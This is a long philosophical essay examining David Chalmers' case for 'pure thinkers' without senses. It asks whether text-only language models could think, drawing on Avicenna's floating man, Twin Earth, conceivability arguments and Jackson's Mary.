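# Thinking without senses: Chalmers' pure thinkers and the case of language models

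## The question and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a being must be able to sense in order to think. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image. Aquinas held that whatever is in the intellect was first in the senses, and Hume traced every simple idea back to an earlier impression. Plato, by contrast, believed that we think about the forms before we have bodies, and Descartes described a pure intellect that works independently of the senses. The dispute now extends to large language models, which learn from text and produce text. The simplest of them have no eyes, ears or skin. If thinking requires senses, these systems seem unable to think, however well they write.

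The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) takes the other side in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, his presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. He argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never been able to sense and have no mental imagery. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think.

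A language model is an artificial neural network, made of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. In training, the network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. They then turn the network into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

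### The argument from sensory grounding

Chalmers sets out the argument he wants to defeat in three lines:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Chalmers draws the argument from several critics. One is the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who held that symbols need a sensory connection to the environment to mean anything. Later critics, who wrote about language models, include Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, and Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun. Most of these critics were writing about meaning or understanding. To extend the argument to *thinking*, Chalmers openly assumes that meaning and thinking go together in an AI system.

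For its March 2023 public debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness billed LeCun, Lake and Browning on the "yes" side and Chalmers, the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan on the "no" side. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write. LeCun has kept to his general view. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports him saying in October 2026 that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions. But this criticism concerns how well models grasp one subject, and a system could fail at physics and still think about something else.

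There are three obvious ways to resist the argument. One can deny that language models lack senses, arguing that a channel for text is itself a sort of sense. One can deny that thought needs senses. Or one can accept the argument for text-only models but deny that it applies to multimodal ones, which also process images and sound and sometimes control a robot body.

The reply that text is itself a sense is weak on its own, because the critic can restate the argument in terms of senses *other than* language. The reply that some models are multimodal does not help text-only systems, and some critics reject it even for multimodal ones. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, contends that models which process images or video still do not truly engage with their environment. Chalmers has some sympathy with both replies but relies mainly on denying that thought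 needs senses. If a being with no senses could think, both the original argument and the restated one fail.

### The sense-thought thesis

The premise that thought needs senses is at this point too loose to test. Chalmers replaces it with what he calls the *sense-thought thesis*: thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. More exactly, it is necessary that any being which thinks at a time *t* was able to sense at *t* or at some earlier time. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily":

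□ ∀S ∀t [S thinks at t → ∃t′ (t′ ≤ t and S is able to sense at t′)]

The thesis concerns the *capacity* to sense, so a person who floats in a dark, silent tank and senses nothing is not a counterexample, because that person could still see if someone turned on a light. The thesis is also a claim about necessity, so it is false if a pure thinker is merely possible, even if nobody ever builds or finds one.

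"Thinking" covers judging and wondering as well as standing states like belief and desire. Chalmers treats judging as the central case. To judge is to take a proposition to be true, for instance that the sky is blue. He also assumes that thinking requires concepts. A thinker in this sense need not be human, and a being that only judged that one plus one is two would count.

The thesis can apply to human beings only or to all possible thinkers, and historically the human version has had most of the attention. One can accept the human version and reject the general one, as Aristotle and Aquinas did, according to Chalmers. They thought that human thought depends on the senses but that God, or an angel, thinks without them. Only the general version is useful for the argument about language models, because a language model is not human. This limits what psychology can contribute. Even if every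 human concept turned out to have a sensory root, one would still need a reason to believe that no other kind of mind could work differently.

The claim that thinking requires senses can be about the past or the present. Chalmers' formulation is about the past, so it allows that a person who loses every sense in an accident can go on thinking, because their thoughts draw on what they once sensed. A version closer to Aristotle requires the thinker to have sensory or *quasi-sensory* capacities now. Quasi-sensory capacities, such as visual imagery, usually derive from the senses but can outlast them.

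The two versions give different results in a case that Chalmers takes from the philosopher Peter Unger. A thinker has lost the senses it once had, and an exact internal duplicate of it springs into existence with no past. On the past-directed version, the duplicate cannot think because it has never been able to sense, even though it is internally identical to a thinker who can. Some believers in sensory grounding will accept that result. Those who find it absurd do better with the present-directed version, on which the duplicate can think provided that it has imagery or something similar. Chalmers does not need to choose between the versions, because he defines a pure thinker as a being that has never been able to sense and has no quasi-sensory capacities. A single pure thinker would therefore refute both.

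Many grounding theorists would say their real claim is that thought depends on sensing, either because sensing gives rise to thought or because it is part of what thought consists in. Chalmers asks only whether thought without the capacity to sense is possible, because that question is simpler and a positive answer would also rule out dependence. If some being could think without ever having been able to sense, then thought as such does not depend on sensing. But if no being could, it would not follow that thought depends on sensing, because the two might always occur together for some other reason.

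### What counts as a sense

Chalmers finds three strands in the ordinary notion of sensing. The first is *input* from the outside world. The second is *experience*, the rich felt quality of seeing red or smelling smoke. The third is *analog* (or iconic) *representation*, a format more like a picture or the rising column in a thermometer than a string of words or digits. Ordinary sight has all three, but they don't always occur together. Visual imagery needs no input, unconscious perception takes in information without sensory experience, and a digital camera system can work without an analog format.

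Under Chalmers' working definition, any one of the three is enough for sensing. This makes his own case harder to prove, because the more things count as sensing, the harder it is to find a thinker that violates the sense-thought thesis. Opponents also care about different strands. Someone who thinks that symbols get their meaning from the environment will stress input, while someone who ties concepts to felt qualities will stress experience. A being that lacked all three would be a counterexample for both. Bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, also count. Chalmers initially excludes introspection of one's own thoughts, but he tracks what would change if it counted.

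On this definition a language model is not a pure thinker, because it receives text from outside and such input is enough to count as having a sense. The first premise of the grounding argument, that language models lack sensory capacities, is therefore false. A critic can avoid this by requiring more of a sense, such as sensory experience or analog representation, and text-only models then arguably have no senses. But the argument works only if "sensory" has the same meaning in both premises, so the critic must also show that thought requires this richer kind of sensing, which is a stronger claim than the one Chalmers set out to refute.

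Whether multimodal models have senses depends on the same choice. Image files carry input from the environment, but text-only models also receive input. The files are normally digital, so they do not obviously supply an analog format. Whether the models have any experience is an open question, and we cannot settle it by looking at the file type.

Because language models take in and produce text, Chalmers compares them with a different imaginary being, the *pure thinker/talker*. This is a pure thinker that can also take in and produce language without hearing or seeing the words, perhaps through a digital feed or some kind of linguistic telepathy. It has no other sensory capacities. Chalmers does not claim that any actual model is such a being, because that would assume that models think and understand.

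### Content and the world outside the thinker

Grounding theorists often worry about what thoughts are *about*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains the content of a belief as how the belief represents the world, so that the belief is true if the world is that way and false otherwise. For example, the content of the belief that water is liquid at room temperature is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions.

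*Internalism* is the view that some content depends only on what is inside the thinker. Philosophers call such content *narrow*, and an exact duplicate of the thinker would share it in any surroundings. *Externalism* is the view that content depends on the thinker's surroundings, community or history. Weak externalists hold this about some thoughts and strong externalists about all of them, so one can consistently be an internalist and a weak externalist.

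The standard case for externalism comes from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. The only relevant difference is that its lakes and rain consist of a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst like water. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and interior monologue. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, and when his counterpart says "water" he refers to XYZ. The two men are the same inside, so what is inside them cannot be all that fixes what their words refer to.

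Putnam's argument was about words, but other philosophers soon extended it to thoughts. They argued that Oscar believes that water is wet, while his counterpart, who has never come across any water, does not. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not really be duplicates. Putnam's other cases, such as one that switches aluminum and molybdenum, avoid this well-known flaw.) Many philosophers have concluded from cases like this that all or nearly all content depends on the thinker's surroundings, and they doubt that narrow content is useful. Others accept that the two men's beliefs differ in this way but hold that the men also share a narrow content, roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid around here is wet". Still others deny that the beliefs differ in this way.

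In the Twin Earth case, Oscar's counterpart has working eyes and a working tongue but no contact with H2O, so his thought is about a different liquid. This supports the claim that surroundings affect *which* thought a person has. It takes further argument to show that a being cut off from its surroundings would have no thoughts at all. Chalmers finds weak externalism very plausible, but he thinks the usual examples do not establish strong externalism, which would rule out pure thinkers.

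### How much Chalmers claims

In the published address, Chalmers says that he will rebut one important argument against thought in language models and will not argue directly that they can think or understand. *Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers 2023), the slides for his talk, also argues that an algorithm that truly minimized its errors in predicting text would plausibly need deep models of the world and genuine thought, so enough optimization should eventually produce them. The slides list possible objections, for instance that some non-thinking algorithm might predict text just as well. The published paper does not rely on the positive argument, and the case for pure thinkers does not need it.

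At the March debate, he also declined to judge existing systems. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) asked whether current models understand and answered "mu", a word from Zen Buddhism for declining a question as badly posed. He suggested that current models may *behave* as if they understand without *experiencing* understanding, and that past a certain point the remaining dispute is about a word.

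Chalmers does not refute the arguments that machines cannot think because of Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal systems or because thought requires biology. He also does not refute the arguments that language models in particular lack consciousness, lack the intention to communicate, or merely parrot statistical patterns. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT is not. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that a bad inference is still an inference, and that whoever makes inferences thinks.

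The reply seems right about people, at least, since a teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong does not conclude that the student made none. But it does little to show that language models think. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that the models infer at all. If the models think, they probably do so by association, as when "Paris" brings "France" to mind, because the methods that directly change a model's transitions are more like conditioning an animal than giving someone reasons.

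## Thought experiments about minds without senses

Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked every sense since birth, including the bodily senses, and he thinks such a person would very likely never come to think. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention as an example, could touch, smell and taste, and she was not born deaf or blind. The case for pure thinkers therefore relies on imagined ones, and philosophers have imagined beings of roughly this kind for about a thousand years.

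### The floating man and his successors

The classic case comes from *On the Soul*, an eleventh-century work by the Persian philosopher Avicenna, or Ibn Sina. Avicenna imagines a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown, with his eyes covered. The man floats in the air without feeling any current, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna says the man would affirm that he exists, but would affirm nothing about his limbs or the outside world. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Later readers also drew conclusions about psychology. Matthew of Aquasparta, for example, used the case to argue that self-consciousness does not require sensory knowledge.

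The floating man thinks while sensing nothing outside himself, but he is not a pure thinker. His eyes work, and his fingers would feel each other if they met. He may also feel the position of his limbs and have mental imagery. The case supports at most the claim that one can think without *using* one's senses. Chalmers mentions that one could go further by arguing that thinking cannot depend on a capacity the thinker is not exercising. This seems doubtful, because seeing and thinking may rely on some of the same brain tissue, which could be active in thought even when no light reaches the eyes.

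Unger's duplicate, from a 1966 paper, has no sensory past at all. It may still have imagery, because the original may have kept some, and in that case it is not a pure thinker either. The case is useful for separating two roles that a sensory history might play. If the history is only the usual way a mind comes to be organized, the duplicate can think, since it has the organization without the history. If the history is part of what makes a mind's states thoughts, as a strong externalist could hold, the duplicate cannot think. The case does not establish which of these views is right.

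Kriegel (2016), in *Précis of The Varieties of Consciousness*, describes Zoe, a woman whose senses have all stopped working and who has lost every memory of what she once saw, heard or felt. She feels neither pain nor pleasure. But she is a mathematical genius who spends her days setting up axioms, defining terms and proving theorems. Chudnoff explains in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology* that Kriegel builds up the case in stages. We first imagine someone who can neither see nor visualize, and then someone who has no perception or imagery in any of the five senses. We also imagine a person who feels no pleasure or pain, and another who has no emotions. Finally, we combine these people into one and stipulate that she does mathematics.

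Zoe has no sensory experience, which brings her closer to a pure thinker than the floating man. Chalmers points out that she still falls short, because her brain processes sensory information and she had sensory experiences in the past. A believer in sensory grounding can say that she learned what "two" means by looking at pairs of things and still relies on this, even though she has forgotten it. In *Consciousness and Thought*, a set of slides from 2008, Chalmers had already imagined a purer mathematician, Thinko, with no sensory processes. Thinko is a pure thinker if it has never had any.

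The last case comes from Robert Sawyer's science fiction novel *Wake*, in which an AI system gradually wakes up and starts to think without any senses. Chalmers allows that the system may hear voices in its head, which would count as auditory imagery, but says we can easily change the story to remove them.

Sawyer's example is stronger because its thinker is not human. Chalmers notes that Berkeley and Reid, like Aristotle and Aquinas, stressed the senses but made exceptions for some thinkers, Berkeley for God and Reid for souls or angels. Their theology suggests that these philosophers saw no contradiction in thought without senses, though it is poor evidence that such beings exist.

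### The argument from conceivability

Chalmers keeps his own example as simple as he can. He imagines a system that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He leaves out geometry, because geometrical thinking might draw on a sense of space. The argument then has four steps:

1. A being that has never been able to sense, has no imagery and thinks only about arithmetic is conceivable at first appearance.
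2. What is conceivable at first appearance is possible, unless there is a defeater.
3. The proposed defeaters fail.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The proof about primes shows why the first step is attractive. Suppose that there were only finitely many primes, p₁ to pₙ. Multiply them all together and add one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Dividing P by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So either P is a new prime, or some prime not on the list divides it. Either way, the list was incomplete. Nothing in this reasoning is about a color, a sound or a texture. Human mathematicians may need to picture the symbols or say the words to themselves to follow it, but the question in the first step is only whether some being could follow it without doing either.

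Some defeaters show that a case only seemed conceivable. Someone who has not heard of Russell's paradox may think they can conceive of the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. A little reasoning shows that this set would contain itself if and only if it did not.

Other defeaters block the inference from conceivability to possibility. The best-known examples come from Saul Kripke. Ancient observers could conceive that Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, were two bodies, but both are the planet Venus. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner 2007) sets out Kripke's reasoning in three lines: if Hesperus is Phosphorus, then it is necessarily Phosphorus; Hesperus is Phosphorus; so Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. We can know the first line by reflection, but it took astronomy to discover the second. The ancient observers had therefore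 conceived something impossible, and they could not have discovered this by reflection alone.

### Could thinking have a hidden essence?

The defeater Chalmers considers most important works in the same way. Suppose psychologists discovered that every clear case of human thinking involves a certain underlying state, T, and that nothing can be in T unless it can sense. We might then conclude that thinking *is* T. If so, thinking is necessarily T, and a being without senses cannot think, however easily we seem to imagine one. A Martian or an AI system that lacked T might do something that looked very much like thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

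He replies that the concept of thinking is not so centered on human beings. In his view, a being that schminks meets every requirement we can find by reflecting on the concept, and so it thinks. He adds that even if this were wrong, schminkers would be on a par with human thinkers.

Putnam's water example is a problem for the first part of this reply. The liquid on his Twin Earth fits everything anyone in 1750 could have said about water, yet most people who accept his argument deny that it is water. A believer in T can say the same about schminking. Chalmers therefore needs a reason to hold that "thinking" works differently from "water".

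Our use of other words gives him some support. We apply "water" and "gold" to kinds of stuff, and let chemists determine which samples belong to them, but we apply "clock" to anything that does the job of keeping time, whether it has a pendulum or a quartz crystal inside. "Thinking" seems more like "clock". If Martians argued with us about politics and found mistakes in our proofs, and a surgeon then discovered that they had no T in their heads, few of us would conclude that they had never had a thought. But this is an intuition about a word, and a critic may not share it.

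The water analogy better supports the second part of the reply. A thirsty traveler on Twin Earth has little reason to care that the liquid in the glass is not really water. Similarly, if a schminker can follow a proof and see that it is valid, it may not matter much that we refuse to call this "thinking". This doesn't rescue the fourth step in the form Chalmers needs, because if thinking is T, then the sense-thought thesis is true and he has shown only that pure *schminkers* are possible, although the thesis would then have lost most of its interest.

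All of this assumes that the imagined being schminks. One requirement we find by reflecting on thinking is surely that thoughts are about something and can be true or false. A critic who believes that only the senses can connect a state to what it is about will say that the being fails this requirement, so it doesn't schmink and the appeal to parity does not apply. The disagreement is then about where content comes from, which the comparison with water cannot settle.

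### Tools, bodies and actions

Chalmers also argues that nobody has a good candidate for T. He considers five theories that might supply one. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds that the usual arguments support only the weak ones. He raises this objection to strong concept empiricism, which holds that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience or representation, and to strong externalism. The other three theories concern tools, the body and action.

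Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark defended the *extended mind* thesis, which holds that thinking can partly consist in the active use of things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone relies on in place of memory. We use such things by perceiving and acting, so if *all* thinking were like this, a being without senses could not think. But Clark and Chalmers argued for the thesis by comparison with inner processes. If an outside process plays the same role as an inner process that we already count as thinking, they said, we should count it as thinking too. This argument starts from ordinary cases of thinking that happen entirely inside the head, so it can hardly show that all thinking extends beyond it.

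According to the *embodied mind* thesis, thinking partly consists in processes that involve the body. The *enactive mind* thesis is the same claim about motor action. To assess these theses, Chalmers relies mostly on recent reviews by psychologists, which suggest that the weak versions of both are much more plausible than the strong ones. He grants that arithmetic may require mental action, but finds it much less plausible that it requires the ability to move a body.

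A child who counts on her fingers is good evidence that some people use their bodies to do some arithmetic. But the strong versions rule out a pure thinker, and to support them one would have to show that all human arithmetic involves the body and that no other kind of being could do arithmetic differently.

This is a fair criticism of the five theories, but it does not rule out a defeater. Chalmers calls his arguments quick and far from conclusive, and allows that someone might yet discover a deep essence that connects at least human thought to sensing.

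### Imagining thought, or only its outward signs

One can also doubt that we have conceived of a pure thinker at all. The philosopher Adam Pautz, whom Chudnoff quotes, says of cases like Zoe's that he cannot positively imagine a mental life with thoughts but no sensory experience. He suggests that if you try, you may imagine seeing blackness and hearing yourself remark that not much is going on, but both of these are sensory experiences.

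Chudnoff explains the disagreement with a distinction that Chalmers drew in earlier work. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. It is *positively* conceivable if we can imagine a specific situation in which it is true. Negative conceivability proves little, because before mathematicians settle a hard conjecture, they can rule out neither it nor its denial, yet one of the two is impossible. So the argument for pure thinkers should rely on positive conceivability, which requires an account of how we can imagine a situation when there is nothing to picture. Trogdon, in *What is non-perceptual positive conceivability?*, reads Chalmers as saying that we represent a particular situation and judge that it makes the claim true.

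On this reading, Pautz asks for the wrong thing, because, as Chudnoff points out, we shouldn't expect a sensory image of a nonsensory state. But Chudnoff also notes that we may be able to tell that we have imagined an F and still be unable to tell whether it is also a G. For example, we may be sure that we have imagined Zoe as Kriegel describes her without being sure that we have imagined someone with conscious experiences.

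Chalmers' arithmetical thinker faces a similar problem. We can easily imagine a sealed machine whose states follow one another in the order of a valid proof, but it is harder to say whether we have imagined a machine that *judges* that there are infinitely many primes. A pocket calculator's states follow the rules of addition, and hardly anyone believes that a calculator judges anything. Chalmers can stipulate that the machine makes judgments, but then a doubter will be less confident that they can conceive of such a machine.

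According to Chudnoff, Kriegel answers this by saying that he can imagine Zoe's inner life as if it were his own. Sacchi and Voltolini (2016), in *Another Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology*, agree with Kriegel's conclusion but doubt that he has shown Zoe to be possible, so they offer a more ordinary case. Vita, an insomniac, covers her eyes, plays the same sounds over and over and lies under a soft blanket, but she stays awake because she cannot stop thinking. She thinks of a figure with a thousand sides and then of a circle, and her mental images do not distinguish the two. She then repeats "Dionysius is Greek" in her head, sometimes meaning the ancient ruler of Syracuse and sometimes his son of the same name. The inner sounds and the mental image stay the same while the thought changes.

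The example is good evidence that imagery does not determine what a person is thinking. Sacchi and Voltolini also conclude that sensory experience merely accompanies thought, so that Vita could have had her thoughts with no sensory experience at all. This doesn't clearly follow, because one thing can be irreducible to another and still depend on it, as Turner (2020) stresses in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*. A tune is not identical to any particular set of notes, since we can play it in another key, but it can't exist without notes. Vita's thoughts might likewise need some imagery, though no particular imagery.

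### The burden of proof

The second step of the argument treats whatever seems conceivable as possible until someone shows otherwise. This helps Chalmers because it leaves his opponents to find a defeater. Sacchi and Voltolini discuss the similar step in Kriegel's argument and ask whether it is enough that nobody has found a defeater, since one may still turn up.

An opponent can also try to use the same principle against him. Perhaps it seems conceivable that thinking *necessarily* requires the capacity to sense. By the principle, this is possible unless there is a defeater. But in S5, the system of modal logic that philosophers most often use for this kind of possibility, anything that is possibly necessary is necessary:

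◇□p → □p

So the principle seems to support the sense-thought thesis as much as its denial. Chalmers' best answer is to limit the principle to positive conceivability. We can describe a particular being that works through a particular proof, but it is hard to say what we would be imagining if we tried to imagine that no possible being could do this. The logic of this answer seems right to me, but it makes the argument depend even more on whether we have really imagined a being that makes judgments.

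Peter van Inwagen doubts that we can judge cases this remote. *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (Hawke 2009) defends his view that we know many everyday possibilities but cannot justify philosophically interesting claims far removed from them. Mallozzi and colleagues report that van Inwagen compares such judgments to eyesight, which we should trust less the farther away an object is. They add that imagination needs some limits, because without them we could "imagine" transparent iron or water without hydrogen.

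Van Inwagen's main reason is that we cannot spell out far-fetched scenarios in enough detail. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* replies that the same complaint would apply to everyday possibilities and leave us knowing hardly anything about what is possible. The paper instead defends a version of the philosopher Stephen Yablo's criterion, on which we may judge something possible if we can imagine a world that we take to make it true.

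The story of the arithmetical thinker doesn't explain what makes one of its states a thought about the number two. A thought experiment doesn't have to supply every detail. I can know that a table could have stood on the other side of the room without knowing how its atoms are arranged. But this detail matters, because believers in sensory grounding say that a being without senses could not have such a thought. Conceivability gives us some reason to think they are wrong, but a theory of how such a state gets its content would give us a much better one.

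### From possible beings to actual ones

Even if Chalmers' argument succeeds, we may learn little from it about the systems that exist. Mallozzi and colleagues distinguish what is physically possible, or consistent with the laws of nature, from what is metaphysically possible, or true in at least one possible world. On the usual view, everything physically possible is also metaphysically possible, but not the other way around. Chalmers' argument is about metaphysical possibility, so pure thinkers could exist in some possible world even if the laws of nature prevent anyone from building one in ours.

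A critic can therefore give up the sense-thought thesis and claim only that, given the actual laws of nature, thinking requires senses. That weaker claim would be enough for the argument against language models. Chalmers lists a similar response in his discussion of Thinko, that Thinko may be possible but is irrelevant to a claim about human beings.

But the critic would then need different evidence. Harnad and others argued from what it takes for a symbol to mean anything, and a single possible exception would refute a claim of that sort. A claim about the laws of nature needs support from observation, and what we know about people provides little. If a child born without any senses would never learn to think, the reason may be how human brains develop, and a machine need not develop in the same way.

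### Must a pure thinker be conscious?

Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious beings that would have no sensory experiences but could experience thinking and reasoning. This assumes that thinking has a *cognitive phenomenology*, a felt quality beyond the images and inner speech that come with it. Turner distinguishes four views. Some philosophers deny that thinking has any felt quality, and others say that this quality is really sensory. A third group holds that it is not sensory but cannot occur without sensory experience, and a fourth holds that it is not sensory and can occur without sensory experience.

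Kriegel belongs to the fourth group and invented Zoe to support its view. When Zoe suddenly realizes how a proof has to go, he says, we can be puzzled about how electrical pulses in her neurons could simply *be* this realization, just as we can be puzzled about how they could be a pain. He takes this puzzlement, the "explanatory gap", to be the mark of conscious experience. So Zoe's realization has a felt quality, which cannot be sensory because she has no sensory experience.

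Chudnoff objects that this reasoning is backwards. When a state puzzles us in this way, it is usually because we have already noticed how it feels. Some explanatory gaps also have nothing to do with feeling. For example, Chudnoff finds it hard to see how a state that is *about* something could be nothing more than vibrating neurons, whether or not it feels like anything. So we cannot use our puzzlement about Zoe to show that her realization has a felt quality.

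Chalmers sympathizes with Kriegel's argument but does not need it. If all experience is sensory, a pure thinker has no experiences, but it is still possible as long as a being without experiences can think. Pure thinkers would be impossible if all experience were sensory and thinking required experience. This combination is a defeater missing from Chalmers' list of five. Both claims are open to dispute. The claim that thinking requires experience is implausible for standing beliefs because, as Turner notes, there is nothing it is like to have a belief that one is not currently thinking about. It is more plausible for judging, which is Chalmers' central case.

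Turner concludes from the fourth view that a conscious AI system, if one is possible, would not need a body. If thinking has a felt quality that does not depend on sensory experience, then consciousness does not require sensory processing. Part of the support comes from reports of meditation in which people seem to be aware only of their thoughts. But people who meditate have working senses and a lifetime of sensory experience, so their reports add little to the floating man thought experiment.

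## Which thoughts would need senses

A being that can think about arithmetic might be able to think about little else. Catherine Wilson, a philosopher whom Chalmers quotes, suggests that Descartes should have warned his readers about something like this. On her account, a soul that outlived its body would be almost nothing, capable at most of thought without images and an intellectual kind of memory. Chalmers agrees that it would probably not be much fun to be a pure thinker, but he argues that such a being could think about a good deal more than numbers. His verdicts, and those for a pure thinker/talker, are roughly these:

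| Concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, logic, self, thinking | Yes | Yes | Nothing obvious |
| Object, property, cause, law, truth | Yes | Yes | Nothing obvious |
| Red, loud, painful | Only by their structure | By their structure and through other people's words | The experience |
| Walking, dancing | Only in theory | In theory and through other people's words | The feel of moving a body |
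| Space | Mathematically | Mathematically and through other people's words | Arguably, how space appears to the senses |
| Time | Mathematically, perhaps fully with introspection | The same | Perhaps nothing |
| "This", said of something one perceives | No | Only by borrowing a speaker's "that" | Perception of the thing |
| Obama, water | Arguably only by description | Yes | For the pure thinker, a causal link |

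### Concepts that seem to need no senses

Chalmers has two reasons for the verdicts in the top rows. It is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for these concepts, and hard to find anything essential that the senses contribute to having them.

In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, Chalmers calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if two duplicate speakers could use it to refer to different things, even when neither relies on how other people use it. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, since Oscar and his counterpart use it for different liquids. "Zero" plausibly is not, because a duplicate of Oscar who counts and subtracts as he does will mean zero by it, whatever liquid is in the lakes around him. Much the same seems true of "and", "therefore", "cause", "law" and "truth".

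These concepts also don't seem to need any particular sense. Children may well learn what a cause is by knocking things over, but another kind of thinker might learn it another way. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives justice and quarks as further examples of things we can think about even though perception does not directly ground our concepts of them.

A pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am" by combining its concepts of itself, thinking and existence. It could also think about the world outside it, for instance by supposing that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* that obey a certain law.

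The verdict on "object" is open to doubt. PhilPapers' *Spatial Experience*, a guide to the literature, raises the question of whether thinking of objects as existing independently of us means thinking of them as occupying space. If it does, a being with a poor grasp of space will also have a poor grasp of objects. Chalmers could reply that, in a less demanding sense, an object is anything that has properties. The number two is an object in this sense, though we don't think of it as having a location.

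Both of Chalmers' reasons are negative, and neither explains what would make some state of a pure thinker a thought about causes.

### Mary and the color red

"Red" does worse on both counts. Chalmers discusses philosopher Ned Block's Inverted Earth example, where grass is red, blood is green, and everyone wears lenses that swap the two colors. An inhabitant who looks at grass can therefore have the same brain state as we do when we look at grass. On the usual view, the inhabitants' word "green" refers to red, because they apply it to red things.

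The more serious problem for a pure thinker is that it has never experienced red. *What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986) describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and black-and-white television, she learns every physical fact about the world, including how eyes and brains respond to color. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see something red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, although he later rejected the argument.

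Chalmers' inventory depends only on the weaker claim that Mary was missing something. In his view, a pure thinker is in her position for every sensory quality, so it could have only an incomplete grasp of the concepts *red*, *loud* and *painful*.

Philosophers disagree about what Mary was missing. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains only abilities, such as the ability to imagine red. Jackson replied that after seeing the tomato, Mary might worry whether other people's experiences are like hers, and that this would not be a worry about her abilities. The dispute matters for pure thinkers because if Lewis and Nemirow are right, Mary could think everything we can think about red before she saw it, but if Jackson is right, there was at least something she could not know.

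### What a pure thinker could believe about red

Jackson grants that a lecture could tell Mary some things about the qualities of experience, for example that the quality we call "yellow" differs from the one we call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from black. A pure thinker could consider a system of such claims.

As a simplified example, suppose that there are six hues in a ring: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. We number them from 0 to 5 and measure the difference between two hues by counting the steps between them the shorter way around:

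d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 6 − |i − j|)

Red and orange then differ by 1, and red and green by 3. A pure thinker can understand this formula because it needs only the concepts of number, property and difference. It could therefore believe that there are six qualities that differ in this way, and that some creatures have experiences with them.

The thinker cannot tell from the formula which quality is red. Every hue in the ring has two others at a distance of 1, two at a distance of 2 and one at a distance of 3. Turning the ring by one step or reflecting it leaves all the differences the same. Twelve ways of matching the six names to the six positions preserve these differences.

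More facts would rule out some of these matchings, since real colors are less evenly arranged. Suppose the thinker also ranks the hues by lightness, which it treats as just another number. If yellow is the lightest, only two of the twelve matchings are left, and one of them swaps red with blue and orange with green. If blue is also darker than red, only one is left. The thinker can now think of red as *the quality in this position*.

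But a family of sounds or smells with the same pattern would fit the description equally well. Chalmers argues that experiences of red and green differ in quality, not only in their relations to other experiences. His evidence is that we can conceive of people whose experiences of the two colors are systematically reversed. If he is right, a description of the pattern leaves out what Mary discovers when she sees the tomato.

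This is why Chalmers calls pure thinkers largely *structuralist* thinkers. They think about the world outside the mind using structural concepts, such as those of logic, mathematics and causation. He compares their hypotheses to scientific hypotheses, which *structural realists* take to describe the structure of the world. A pure thinker's concepts of its own mind may be an exception, because if it is conscious, it may know what reasoning is like as directly as we know what red is like.

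### Having a concept without the experience

Some philosophers deny that Mary is missing any concept. *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (Ball 2009) argues for this from the way we rely on other people for the meanings of our words, which philosophers call *deference*. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, but he could still believe that beeches are trees. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in the joints, he accepts that he was wrong. If he had meant some other disease by "arthritis", his belief might have been true and he would have had nothing to correct. So he had the concept of arthritis all along, even though he was badly mistaken about it.

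Ball argues that Mary can have the concept *red* in the same way. While she is in her room, she can believe, as people with normal sight do, that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. After she leaves, she can truly say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red and now knows. This suggests that she uses the same concept in wondering and in knowing. She also does not seem to gain thousands of new beliefs when she leaves. For instance, she would not be surprised to find that what it is like to see red is not a number.

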